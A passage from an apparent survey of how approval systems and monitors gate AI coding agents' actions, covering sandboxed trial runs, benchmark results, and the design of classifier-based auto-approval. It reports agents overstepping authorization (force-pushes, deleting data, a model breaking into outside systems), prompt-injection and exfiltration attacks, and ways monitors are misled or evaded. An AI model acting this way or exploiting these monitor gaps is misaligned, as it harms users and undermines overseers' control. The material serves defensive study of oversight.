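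Hossain and colleagues compared versions with and without this memory on 120 sessions that they wrote themselves. In 95 of these, one turn completed a harmful sequence. In one session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and sends the contents to an outside address. In another, it tries to delete a file three times, is refused each time, and then asks to read a sensitive file.

| | Without session memory | With session memory |
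|---|---|---|
| Decisive turns caught, of 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Legitimate sessions interrupted, of 25 | 0 | 0 |

The result shows that the monitor can use the four records to detect the patterns they were designed for, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in practice. The same team wrote the rules and the sessions and chose decisive turns that look harmless in isolation, which explains the zero. Hossain and colleagues describe results on their own templates as upper bounds and haven't tested the session memory on real agent sessions. With only 25 legitimate sessions, the true rate of interruptions could be as high as 14 percent.

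In another test, which used single plans, the monitor flagged 1 of 25 safe plans generated from the team's own templates. It flagged 16 of 35 in a second set, which the team wrote without matching the wording of the rules, although in 13 of those 16 cases it only asked the user to confirm.

The session memory is also crude. The rule that catches the leaked file applies whenever an agent tries to send anything after accessing something sensitive. Like Schneider's ban on sending after reading, it would apparently also block messages unrelated to the file.

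*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and monitor that keep a more detailed record. In the paper's example, an agent should look up Alice's address in a directory and send her the public parts of a confidential report once. The table lists what the monitor stores and how it uses each record.

| What the monitor stores | What it can then refuse |
|---|---|
| How confidential each piece of data is | Sending the full report |
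| Which earlier call produced each piece of data | Sending public text from another source in place of the report |
| The address that the directory returned | Sending the report to an address from a planted instruction |
| How often the agent has used each permission | Sending the report a second time |
| The order of earlier calls | Sending before a required review |

The agent never passes the report's text to the email tool. It refers to a stored result by an identifier, and the monitor retrieves the data and its history, so the agent can't claim to be sending the public version while attaching the full one. The application's developers supply a trusted function that selects the public fields and marks the result as public. This solves the problem of the summary totals, but the monitor can't check that the function leaves out everything confidential.

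A failed attempt to send also uses up the permission, because the email may have gone out despite the error message. This can wrongly block a retry if the mail server was down, but it keeps the agent from sending the report twice.

Even rules this detailed can leave a gap. Shivakumar and colleagues found that their policy required the email's text to come from the trusted function but didn't restrict the function's input, so an agent could run an attacker's text through it and send the result to Alice. The monitor had the information needed to stop this, and adding one rule about the function's input closed the gap.

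Their main experiment is about whether a change to the permissions breaks workflows that used to succeed. The researchers wrote 51 changes, and their checks approved all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. These cases don't measure how well the monitor stops attacks.

### Giving the approver a complete log

A complete log of the session does not replace these special records. In Fong's hierarchy, a monitor with the full history can enforce every rule that one with a partial history can. But reviewers in the user study still approved nearly a third of the harmful requests when using the third screen, which contained a complete log. In the longest workflows, which had 12 steps, they approved 20 of 60.

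Software isn't affected by fatigue, but it can use only what the log contains. Sistla and colleagues point out that monitors based on event logs miss any flow of data that the harness didn't record. For example, a log entry may show that `build.py` ran successfully but not that the script copied a customer list into a temporary file. Even an unabridged log that lists every tool call can therefore omit a fact the approver needs.

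*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that a monitor must treat two histories alike if they look the same in its record. This is the counterpart, for whole histories, of Alglave and Cousot's condition. Suppose an agent is handling two computer failures, and a manager approves a repair for one of them. If the log records the approval but not which failure it was for, the monitor can't determine which failure the agent may repair.

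Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change the answer. Ferrando considers a rule that counts how many events have passed since an approval. If the limit is six and the log omits routine diagnostic checks, an approval from twenty events ago may appear to be within it.

A log also has to show which of an agent's attempted actions took effect. If a monitor treats a blocked request as a permanent violation, it will refuse every later request, including valid ones. Clearing its memory after each refusal isn't safe either, because that could erase an approval or the withdrawal of one. Ferrando recommends keeping the attempt in the record but judging the next request by the actions that took effect. He also notes that an ordered log doesn't prevent harm when calls run at the same time, as Peng and Wu's competing transfers did.

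Finally, a perfect record of the past may not be enough to apply limited permissions correctly. Shivakumar and colleagues prove this with a case like this one. An agent has one permission to send a single email to Ana or Ben, and another to send a single email to Ana or Carla. It emails Ana first, and the gate must decide which permission to use up. Using the first prevents the agent from emailing Ben later, and using the second prevents it from emailing Carla. The right choice depends on whom the agent will want to email next, which no log can show.

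The proof assumes that the gate can't later change which permission it counted an email against. If it could, it would move Ana's email to the other permission when the agent asked to write to Ben or Carla. But it would still let the agent email Ana twice, because both permissions cover her. A user who wants her to get only one message has to set a separate limit for her.

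## When the approver does not know what the action will do

A session log covers only what has already happened. To judge the next command, an approver also needs to know what it will change, and often can't tell from the command's text alone.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and compile a project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The build tool `make` takes its instructions from a file in the project, the Makefile. The "clean" instruction might delete a folder of temporary files that the next step recreates in one project, but delete the source code and the entire version history in another. An approver that reads only the command has to give the same verdict in both cases. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce Caper, an approval system that runs each command in isolation and judges what the command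 did.

### What a command sets off

Package installers, such as `python3 setup.py` in the earlier example, raise the same problem. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval requests with what happened when the commands ran. It sorted effects into six classes, such as starting a process, changing a file or using the network. Forty of the requests left out at least one class of effect that later occurred.

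Much of the missing information was available in advance. General knowledge about commands, such as the fact that installers write files, reduced the 40 incomplete cases to 17. Reading the project's configuration files reduced them to 13, all test cases that the researchers had built. In 11 runs on real public projects, the number of incomplete cases fell from 10 to 2 and then to 0.

The effect of a command to industrial equipment depends on the state of the machine. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is acceptable if the machine's light curtain, a beam that detects people reaching in, is clear, but dangerous if something is blocking it.

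Four small language models judged 15 commands, each under two machine states that required opposite verdicts. Without the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, even with the safety rules. With the state added, the models got both verdicts right for 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 commands. The model that scored 0 still denied nearly everything, even though it had the information it needed to judge correctly.

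### Why no checker can predict every program

An approver could read the Makefile and any scripts it calls. This often shows what the action will do, but no procedure can determine that for every program.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. If such a checker existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then infects other programs if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". The checker would be wrong either way. The argument also works if the program deletes files instead of infecting them.

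Prediction can still be useful. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. The proof shows that a predictor must sometimes be wrong or give no answer, but not how often this happens with ordinary build scripts.

### Predictions in practice

Zhang and colleagues also tested predictions made before the commands ran. On 17 workflows, a program that read the project's files predicted on average 93 percent of the effect classes that later occurred, and 94 percent of its predictions were correct. It predicted the complete set correctly in 13 workflows, compared with 9 for predictions based on the command alone.

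Those are good results, but the classes are coarse. Deleting temporary files and deleting source code both count as changes to files, so even a perfect prediction of the class wouldn't distinguish the two Makefiles.

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the results of code changes they had run, so that it could predict which other parts of a system a change would break. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed breakages and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. On artificial systems that were not in the training data, the model scored 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a conventional analysis that follows the recorded links between components.

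Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because two systems with identical records can behave differently if one has a link that nobody recorded. Su and colleagues therefore convert predictions into probabilities and work out when a real test is worth its cost. Suppose a component has a 30 percent chance of breaking. A break would cost $1,000, updating the component in advance costs $100, and testing it costs $20. Doing nothing costs $300 on average. Testing first and updating only if necessary costs an average of $20 + 0.3 × $100 = $50, so the test is worth running.

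### Caper step by step

A trial run lets the approver see what an action does instead of predicting it. The idea is older than AI agents. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) described an environment where users could try new software without risking damage to their computers. Tether, the monitor that tracks confidential files, also runs commands in a disposable copy, but it compares the results with fixed rules, while Caper has a language model judge whether they fit the user's task.

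The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. For each shell command, Caper does the following:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and a time limit. It records the command's system calls and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the effects. The report lists files that changed, attempts to use the network, text the command printed, and reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. Where data may have moved, it names the files the same process had read beforehand.
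4. It sends the report to the approver, along with the user's task, the earlier conversation and the command. The approver returns "allow" or "block" with a reason.
5. If the verdict is "allow", Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the verdict is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try a safer way.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like a routine check of the project's dependencies. The approver blocked it after the report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that commonly holds passwords, and then tried to connect to outside addresses.

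The raw record of system calls is too long to pass on in full. On one benchmark, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes, while the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The instructions tell the approver not to follow any commands that appear in the report, because a malicious script can print any text, and not to treat a run without visible network activity as proof that a command is safe.

When a command is allowed, Caper keeps the result of the trial run, so the run the approver judged is the one that takes effect. Running the command again would reopen the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because something could change between the two runs. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The verdict takes about three seconds, with or without a report.

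### SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, has 716 tasks in realistic software projects, divided by the source of the danger:

- In 289 tasks, someone has planted malicious instructions in a file or a tool's output.
- In 186 tasks, the request is reasonable and there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to fix one table.
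- In 241 tasks, the request seems reasonable until the agent notices a warning in the project, such as a sign that a database is in live use.

SABER evaluates the agent's actions and the state it left the project in. Rules flag harmful commands and changes, and a language model can add violations the rules missed but can't remove those they flagged. SABER simulates network services. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 13 models Hu and colleagues tested, but it still caused harm in 54.7 percent of runs, excluding those where it was unable to do the task.

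Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only shell commands. They also corrected the scoring, which had sometimes counted a script as run when the agent had only written it. The correction lowered the harm figures for every system. Under the original scoring, Caper's harm rate was 9.0 percent and the next lowest was 16.0 percent.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is built from tasks by Zhong and colleagues. In each task, the user asks the agent to run a tool for an ordinary purpose, for example "Deploy the project to the staging directory by running ./tool". The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The harmful code is in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts, or a compiled program whose source code is gone.

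Each of these 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the tool in the twin is always a false block.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Five approvers that judge text | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS, where the agent undoes its own changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
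| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approvers that judged text could hardly tell the dangerous tasks from their safe counterparts. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, blocked the harmful command in 14.7 percent of dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 15.7 percent of safe ones. Caper blocked 84.3 percent of the harmful commands and 1.0 percent of the harmless ones.

On YoloFS-Ext, Caper also helped agents finish their work, raising the share of dangerous tasks completed safely from 17.6 percent without approval to 60.8 percent. In one task, after Caper blocked a deployment tool that overwrote source code, the agent itself copied the files to the staging directory. But on SABER, safe completions fell from 57.4 to 48.6 percent, while the agent more often refused or stopped to consult the user before doing any harm.

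Each system ran each task only once, so small differences in these results may be due to chance. YoloFS-Ext may favor Caper, because the same team built both and the hidden harm in YoloFS-Ext is always a deleted or overwritten file, which Caper's report is good at showing. Every approver worked with the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested only without approval, caused harm in 52.7 percent of SABER tasks, so the benefit of an approver may depend heavily on the agent.

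In the comparison with Claude Code's auto mode, Wu and colleagues ran the official program with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The resulting harm rates of 14.8 percent on SABER and 62.7 percent on YoloFS-Ext therefore don't show how the product performs with Anthropic's own models.

The setup is more informative about the value of observed effects. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approver model, reduced harm to 10.0 percent on SABER and 6.9 percent on YoloFS-Ext.

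### Predicted and observed effects

To test whether the trial run was necessary, Wu and colleagues gave an approver different kinds of evidence on YoloFS-Ext. For the predictions, a model read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and described the effects it expected. The first four rows of the table use Caper's usual approver model, and the last two use a weaker one.

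| What the approver sees | Harmful outcomes | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |
| Weaker approver, conversation and command | 25.5% | 41.2% | 53.9% |
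| Weaker approver, with observed effects | 33.3% | 44.1% | 4.9% |

The approver prevented harm at least as well with predictions as with observations. The difference between 3.9 and 7.8 percent is four tasks and may be due to chance. But the approver blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins with predictions and only one with observations.

Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. This is easiest to understand for compiled programs, which the predicting model couldn't read. The approver blocked all 24 of those twins, but it also blocked 39 of the 78 whose code was readable. A prediction can be wrong or miss something deep in a chain of scripts, so a cautious approver may block a tool even when the prediction contains nothing harmful. A report that the tool ran and created three files in the staging folder leaves much less doubt.

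When the approver saw only the command, its verdicts depended on how the command looked. It blocked every safe twin that ran `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but almost none that ran `make go`.

If the rates in the table applied to the earlier example of 100 requests, 4 of them harmful, an approver given predictions would block about 59 of the 96 harmless requests. An approver given observations would block about 1. In return, predictions would prevent roughly one more harmful outcome per 640 requests. The benchmark counts a twin as blocked if the approver stopped its tool even once, so an agent might still finish the task another way, but it would lose time.

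The changed lines helped mainly with overwritten files. Without them, harm from overwriting rose from 3 tasks to 10, while harm from deletion stayed about the same, going from 5 to 4. A list of changed files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwritten file only as a change in size.

The weaker approver made far fewer false blocks when it had the report but didn't prevent more harm. Seeing an action's effects apparently doesn't make up for poor judgement about whether they are acceptable. The usual approver did even better with only the command and the report, which left 1.0 percent harm and no false blocks. The hidden damage in these tasks looks wrong whatever the user asked for, but the approver would also need the request if the same deletion could be right in one task and wrong in another.

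### Leaving the agent to undo its changes

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, also shows the effects of each command, but to the agent that proposed the command. Changes go into a staging area instead of the real files. After each command, the agent gets a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. The changes that remain at the end become permanent only if the user accepts them.

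Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In one of these, a code style checker deleted two files, and the agent remarked that this was unusual. In the other 3 tasks, the agent saw the changes but accepted them. For example, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. The user could still have rejected these changes.

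In the larger test on YoloFS-Ext, the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Only 3 of those 66 tasks ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. Only 22.5 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in safe completion, compared with 60.8 percent under Caper. The agent seems able to repair damage once it notices it, but it often fails to notice.

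This test is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them, so a careful user might have prevented some of the harm. They also reproduced only the part of the system that the agent sees, and blocked nothing. The full design can require the user's permission before a command reads a sensitive file, because a snapshot cannot undo the read.

On SABER, YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than no approval, 21.2 percent against 19.7. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Wu and colleagues point to a real weakness: an agent can't take back a password once it has sent it. Caper's approver sees the attempt to send it while the network is still off.

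### Effects that a rollback cannot reach

A rollback works only until an effect is committed. *Cordon* (2026), a design for undoing agents' actions, considers an effect committed once it becomes permanent or visible outside the system, and the system can no longer reverse it automatically. A file in Caper's container is committed after the verdict, while an email is committed when the mail server accepts it.

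With the network off, a trial run can show that a command tried to send something, and where. This may be enough to block a leak, but it doesn't show what would have happened next. A program that waits for a reply may stop when none comes, so the trial run never shows its later effects. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording program that returns made-up replies. Even then, if the approver allows a payment, the system still has to make the real one. Facts can change between the trial run and the payment, and the bank may respond differently from the recording program.

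Designers can keep actions that could cause lasting harm out of trial runs. *SPECMEM* (2026) describes a system that saves time by running some tool calls before it has verified them. Its designers label each tool by whether running it early could cause such harm. The system may run a read-only call early, but a transfer of funds has to wait for verification.

Trial runs also miss delayed effects. A command may schedule a job that deletes the customer database on Friday. The trial run shows that the command created the job, but it doesn't show Friday's deletion, so the approver has to read the job's instructions and predict what they will do. Under Caper's instructions, the approver must look for such delayed behaviour, but the system can't observe it. In a review of malware research, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger among the problems that no procedure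 can solve in general.

An attacker who knows about the trial run could write a tool that does nothing harmful when it detects a sandbox, or one that spreads its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so the harm rates may be too low for hostile code.

Caper also reviews only shell commands. If an agent overwrites a configuration file with its editing tool, the call already contains the new text, and Caper leaves the decision to the agent's own software. A trial run on the operator's machine would itself be the dangerous act, so the gate has to read the light curtain before the machine moves.

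## Approvers that are shown only part of the record

More facts can lead real approvers to worse decisions because they can get tired, distracted or misled, whereas a perfect reasoner could ignore the facts that didn't matter. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper on tools with hidden damage, for example, the approver did best when it saw only a command and its observed effects, without the conversation that had led to the command.

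Auto mode in Claude Code is designed to show its classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode had become the default for terminal sessions on every plan by November 2026.

### How auto mode decides

In its March 2026 description of the design, Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers.

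| Tier | What it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and actions that match the user's own rules | The fixed list or the user's rule decides |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | Auto mode allows them, because the user can review them later through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | The classifier decides |

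The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking answers with a single yes or no. If it allows the call, the call runs without going to the second stage. If it blocks the call, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.

In the earlier example of a request to "clean up old branches", suppose the agent proposes a command that deletes six branches from the shared server. The classifier receives the request and the command, but not the list of branches the agent looked up or the agent's remark that all six are obsolete.

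The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action does, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the call that wrote it. The classifier must also treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent learns the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

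### Results from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff, used to measure false blocks. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
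|---|---|---|
| Harmless staff calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through more of the harmful actions. If one call in a thousand were overeager, the second stage would avoid blocking nearly 800 harmless calls for every additional overeager action it allowed.

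The 17 percent is about nine actions out of 52, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). That didn't authorize a force-push, a command that overwrites the version history on the server. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took this as consent to the new one.

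The classifier already had the user's words in these cases, so showing it more of the record probably wouldn't have helped. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to its current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. The permission covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing one.

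### The case for hiding the rest

Anthropic's argument for withholding material has three premises:

1. The agent's words can talk the classifier into a bad verdict.
2. The classifier rarely needs what it doesn't see.
3. Hiding tool results sometimes conceals where a name or number came from, but this is a tolerable price for keeping planted instructions away from the classifier.

Anthropic compared its design with two alternatives. A classifier that also saw the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on the overeager actions. A classifier that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

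The second comparison is good evidence that an approver needs the user's words. The first is harder to interpret. Anthropic gives no figures for it, and in a set of about 50 actions a difference of two or three could easily be chance. The comparison also added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time, so it doesn't show which of them made the approver's decisions worse. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing.

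### Excuses and admissions

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) supports the first premise more directly. It took 800 recorded runs of web agents and rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Judge models then decided whether each agent had completed its task.

In one run, the user wanted a hotel from March 30, but the agent clicked on March 31. The judge correctly marked the run as a failure. After the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that the site had confirmed March 30, the judge marked the run as a success, although the screenshots hadn't changed. For GPT-4o and one other judge, invented progress of this kind raised the share of failed runs they marked as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced GPT-4o's increase from 27 points to 18.

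These judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and they were assessing whether agents had succeeded, not whether to permit their actions. But a more recent case shows the same weakness in a safety monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, and in its reasoning it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later gave the record to a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. It saw the tool results both times, so this is evidence for hiding the agent's words but not the tool results.

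A second incident from the same investigation suggests the opposite. An internal research model broke into an outside system, then noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The monitor would have caught this incident, but only because of that description. It flagged nothing in the user's messages, the tool calls or the tool results. Auto mode's classifier, which never sees the reasoning, would have blocked 7 percent of this model's actions, compared with 66 percent of Mythos 5's. Anthropic suggests the rate may be so low because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode's instructions permit.

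OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also found that, in almost every setting tested, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. In many of these tests, monitors had to judge why a model had acted as it did, for instance whether it had relied on a hint, and reasoning is the most direct evidence of that. An approver mostly needs to know what an action does and whether the user wanted it, so reasoning may help less there. The advantage may also shrink with newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors could use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra.

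These findings are consistent if an agent's admission of harm is good evidence but its denial is not. An approver could then block a call because of what the agent says, but never allow one for that reason. Anthropic likewise considers auto mode and reasoning monitoring complementary, because each can catch an agent that the other would miss.

### Facts the classifier turned out to need

Anthropic illustrates the second premise with a file that tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address. The classifier never sees the file and doesn't need to, because sending passwords to an outsider is wrong unless the user asked for it, whatever prompted the agent to try.

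This reasoning works when the call looks bad by itself, but the harm from a command like `git reset --hard` depends on the situation. The command discards all changes that the user hasn't yet saved to the version history, so it does no harm if there are none but could otherwise destroy a day's work. An agent would normally check for unsaved changes by running `git status`, but the classifier doesn't see the output because it is a tool result. Similarly, uploading code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public.

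By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier both of these facts, along with explicit rules about where secrets and confidential data may go. It made the changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The classifier's miss rate on all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

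More context evidently helped, so the second premise was too optimistic. Anthropic added the facts and the rules together and doesn't report the effect on false blocks, so it's unclear how much the context helped. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

According to the documentation, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether there is unsaved work. The agent therefore doesn't choose the wording, and text planted in a file is unlikely to reach the classifier. Tool results are still generally hidden from it. Anthropic thus still objects to unreliable sources, but no longer holds that the classifier can do without the information they contain.

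The classifier now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent. The file gives it more information about what the user wants, but anyone who can edit the file could in principle influence the classifier's decisions.

### What lost provenance costs

The third premise covers cases like the agent that tried to cancel the wrong computing job. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up, and Anthropic accepts this limitation.

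Sometimes the agent can put the missing fact into the call. Suppose it proposes to delete the folder whose path is stored in the variable `$DIR`, and nothing the classifier can see shows which folder that is. Under the currently documented rules, the classifier blocks the command, and the agent can try again with the full path written out. The path shows what the command will delete, but not why the agent chose that folder.

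This approach depends on false blocks causing little disruption. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 200 reviewed calls has about a 55 percent chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. That would be a serious problem if every block ended the session, but Anthropic reports that a false block usually requires only one retry.

OpenAI made a different choice for Auto-review, the equivalent feature in its coding agent Codex: its *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewing model sees relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of artificial overeager actions and 99.3 percent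 of artificial prompt injections. These results show that a reviewer can read tool results and still resist many planted instructions, although testers did find ways to mislead it. The figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate, which comes from real sessions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence for hiding tool results, because the agents themselves account for nearly all of the difference. With no approver, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against the Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

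### Trusted facts as shortcuts

Context from a reliable source can also make an approver check less. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight monitor models 237 written solutions to hard physics problems and asked them to find mistakes in the reasoning. They scored each monitor by averaging the share of flawed solutions it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed.

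Telling the monitors the correct final answer raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.80. But the extra mistakes they caught were in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and there was no evidence that they did better on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors a false answer, labelled as correct, that matched the flawed solution's conclusion. The share of flawed solutions these monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. The monitors were apparently comparing conclusions instead of checking the argument.

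Auto mode's errors about consent look similar, although physics solutions are very different from tool calls. The classifier found something that resembled an approval and didn't check whether it covered the action. Showing an approver a record of past approvals could therefore increase false allows if the record is wrong or only loosely relevant.

### Testers who approved dangerous commands

People can miss a dangerous command even when everything they need is on the screen. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a study. The testers knew it was about coding but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

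The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers would have added almost nothing, because they rarely caught commands the classifier missed.

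Their performance also got worse over a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't fully explain their poor performance, since even at the start they approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

The study measures whether testers ignored context they had been shown. Each command was recognizably dangerous without further facts, so the result gives little evidence about how much an approver should see. It gives none about commands whose danger depends on circumstances, which are harder for both people and classifiers to judge.

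People may be better at refusing harmful requests than the testers' results suggest, because the testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. In the earlier study of invoice workflows, volunteers refused 45 percent of harmful requests even with the shortest description, but judging requests was their only task, and half of the requests were harmful. A programmer at work is probably more like the testers, because nearly every prompt is harmless and reading it delays the real task.

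Anthropic wrote in March that someone who examines every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode's classifier, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approval rates in real use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate because Auto-review is software. Users reject 39 percent of plans, which is better, though still rough, evidence that they pay less attention to single prompts.

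Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

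This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions of each kind and don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

Amazon reports similar approval figures for its coding agent Kiro in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026). Over one week, Kiro's command-line version asked permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls, and users approved 97.1 percent of those requests. Users had turned off approvals altogether in 13.4 percent of sessions.

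Kiro's new feature has a model review any action that the user's rules don't cover. In a week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70 percent of actions and the model reviewed the other 30 percent. It handled roughly 97 percent of the reviewed actions without asking the user, blocked under 1 percent, and sent about 2 percent to the user, or about 6 of every 1,000 actions overall. These figures show that the feature interrupts people less, but Giri and Raina give no error rates, so it's unclear how often its verdicts are right.

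### Tests from outside

Most of these numbers come from companies describing products they sell. In response to Anthropic's August results, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running a harmless-looking helper program that steals data.

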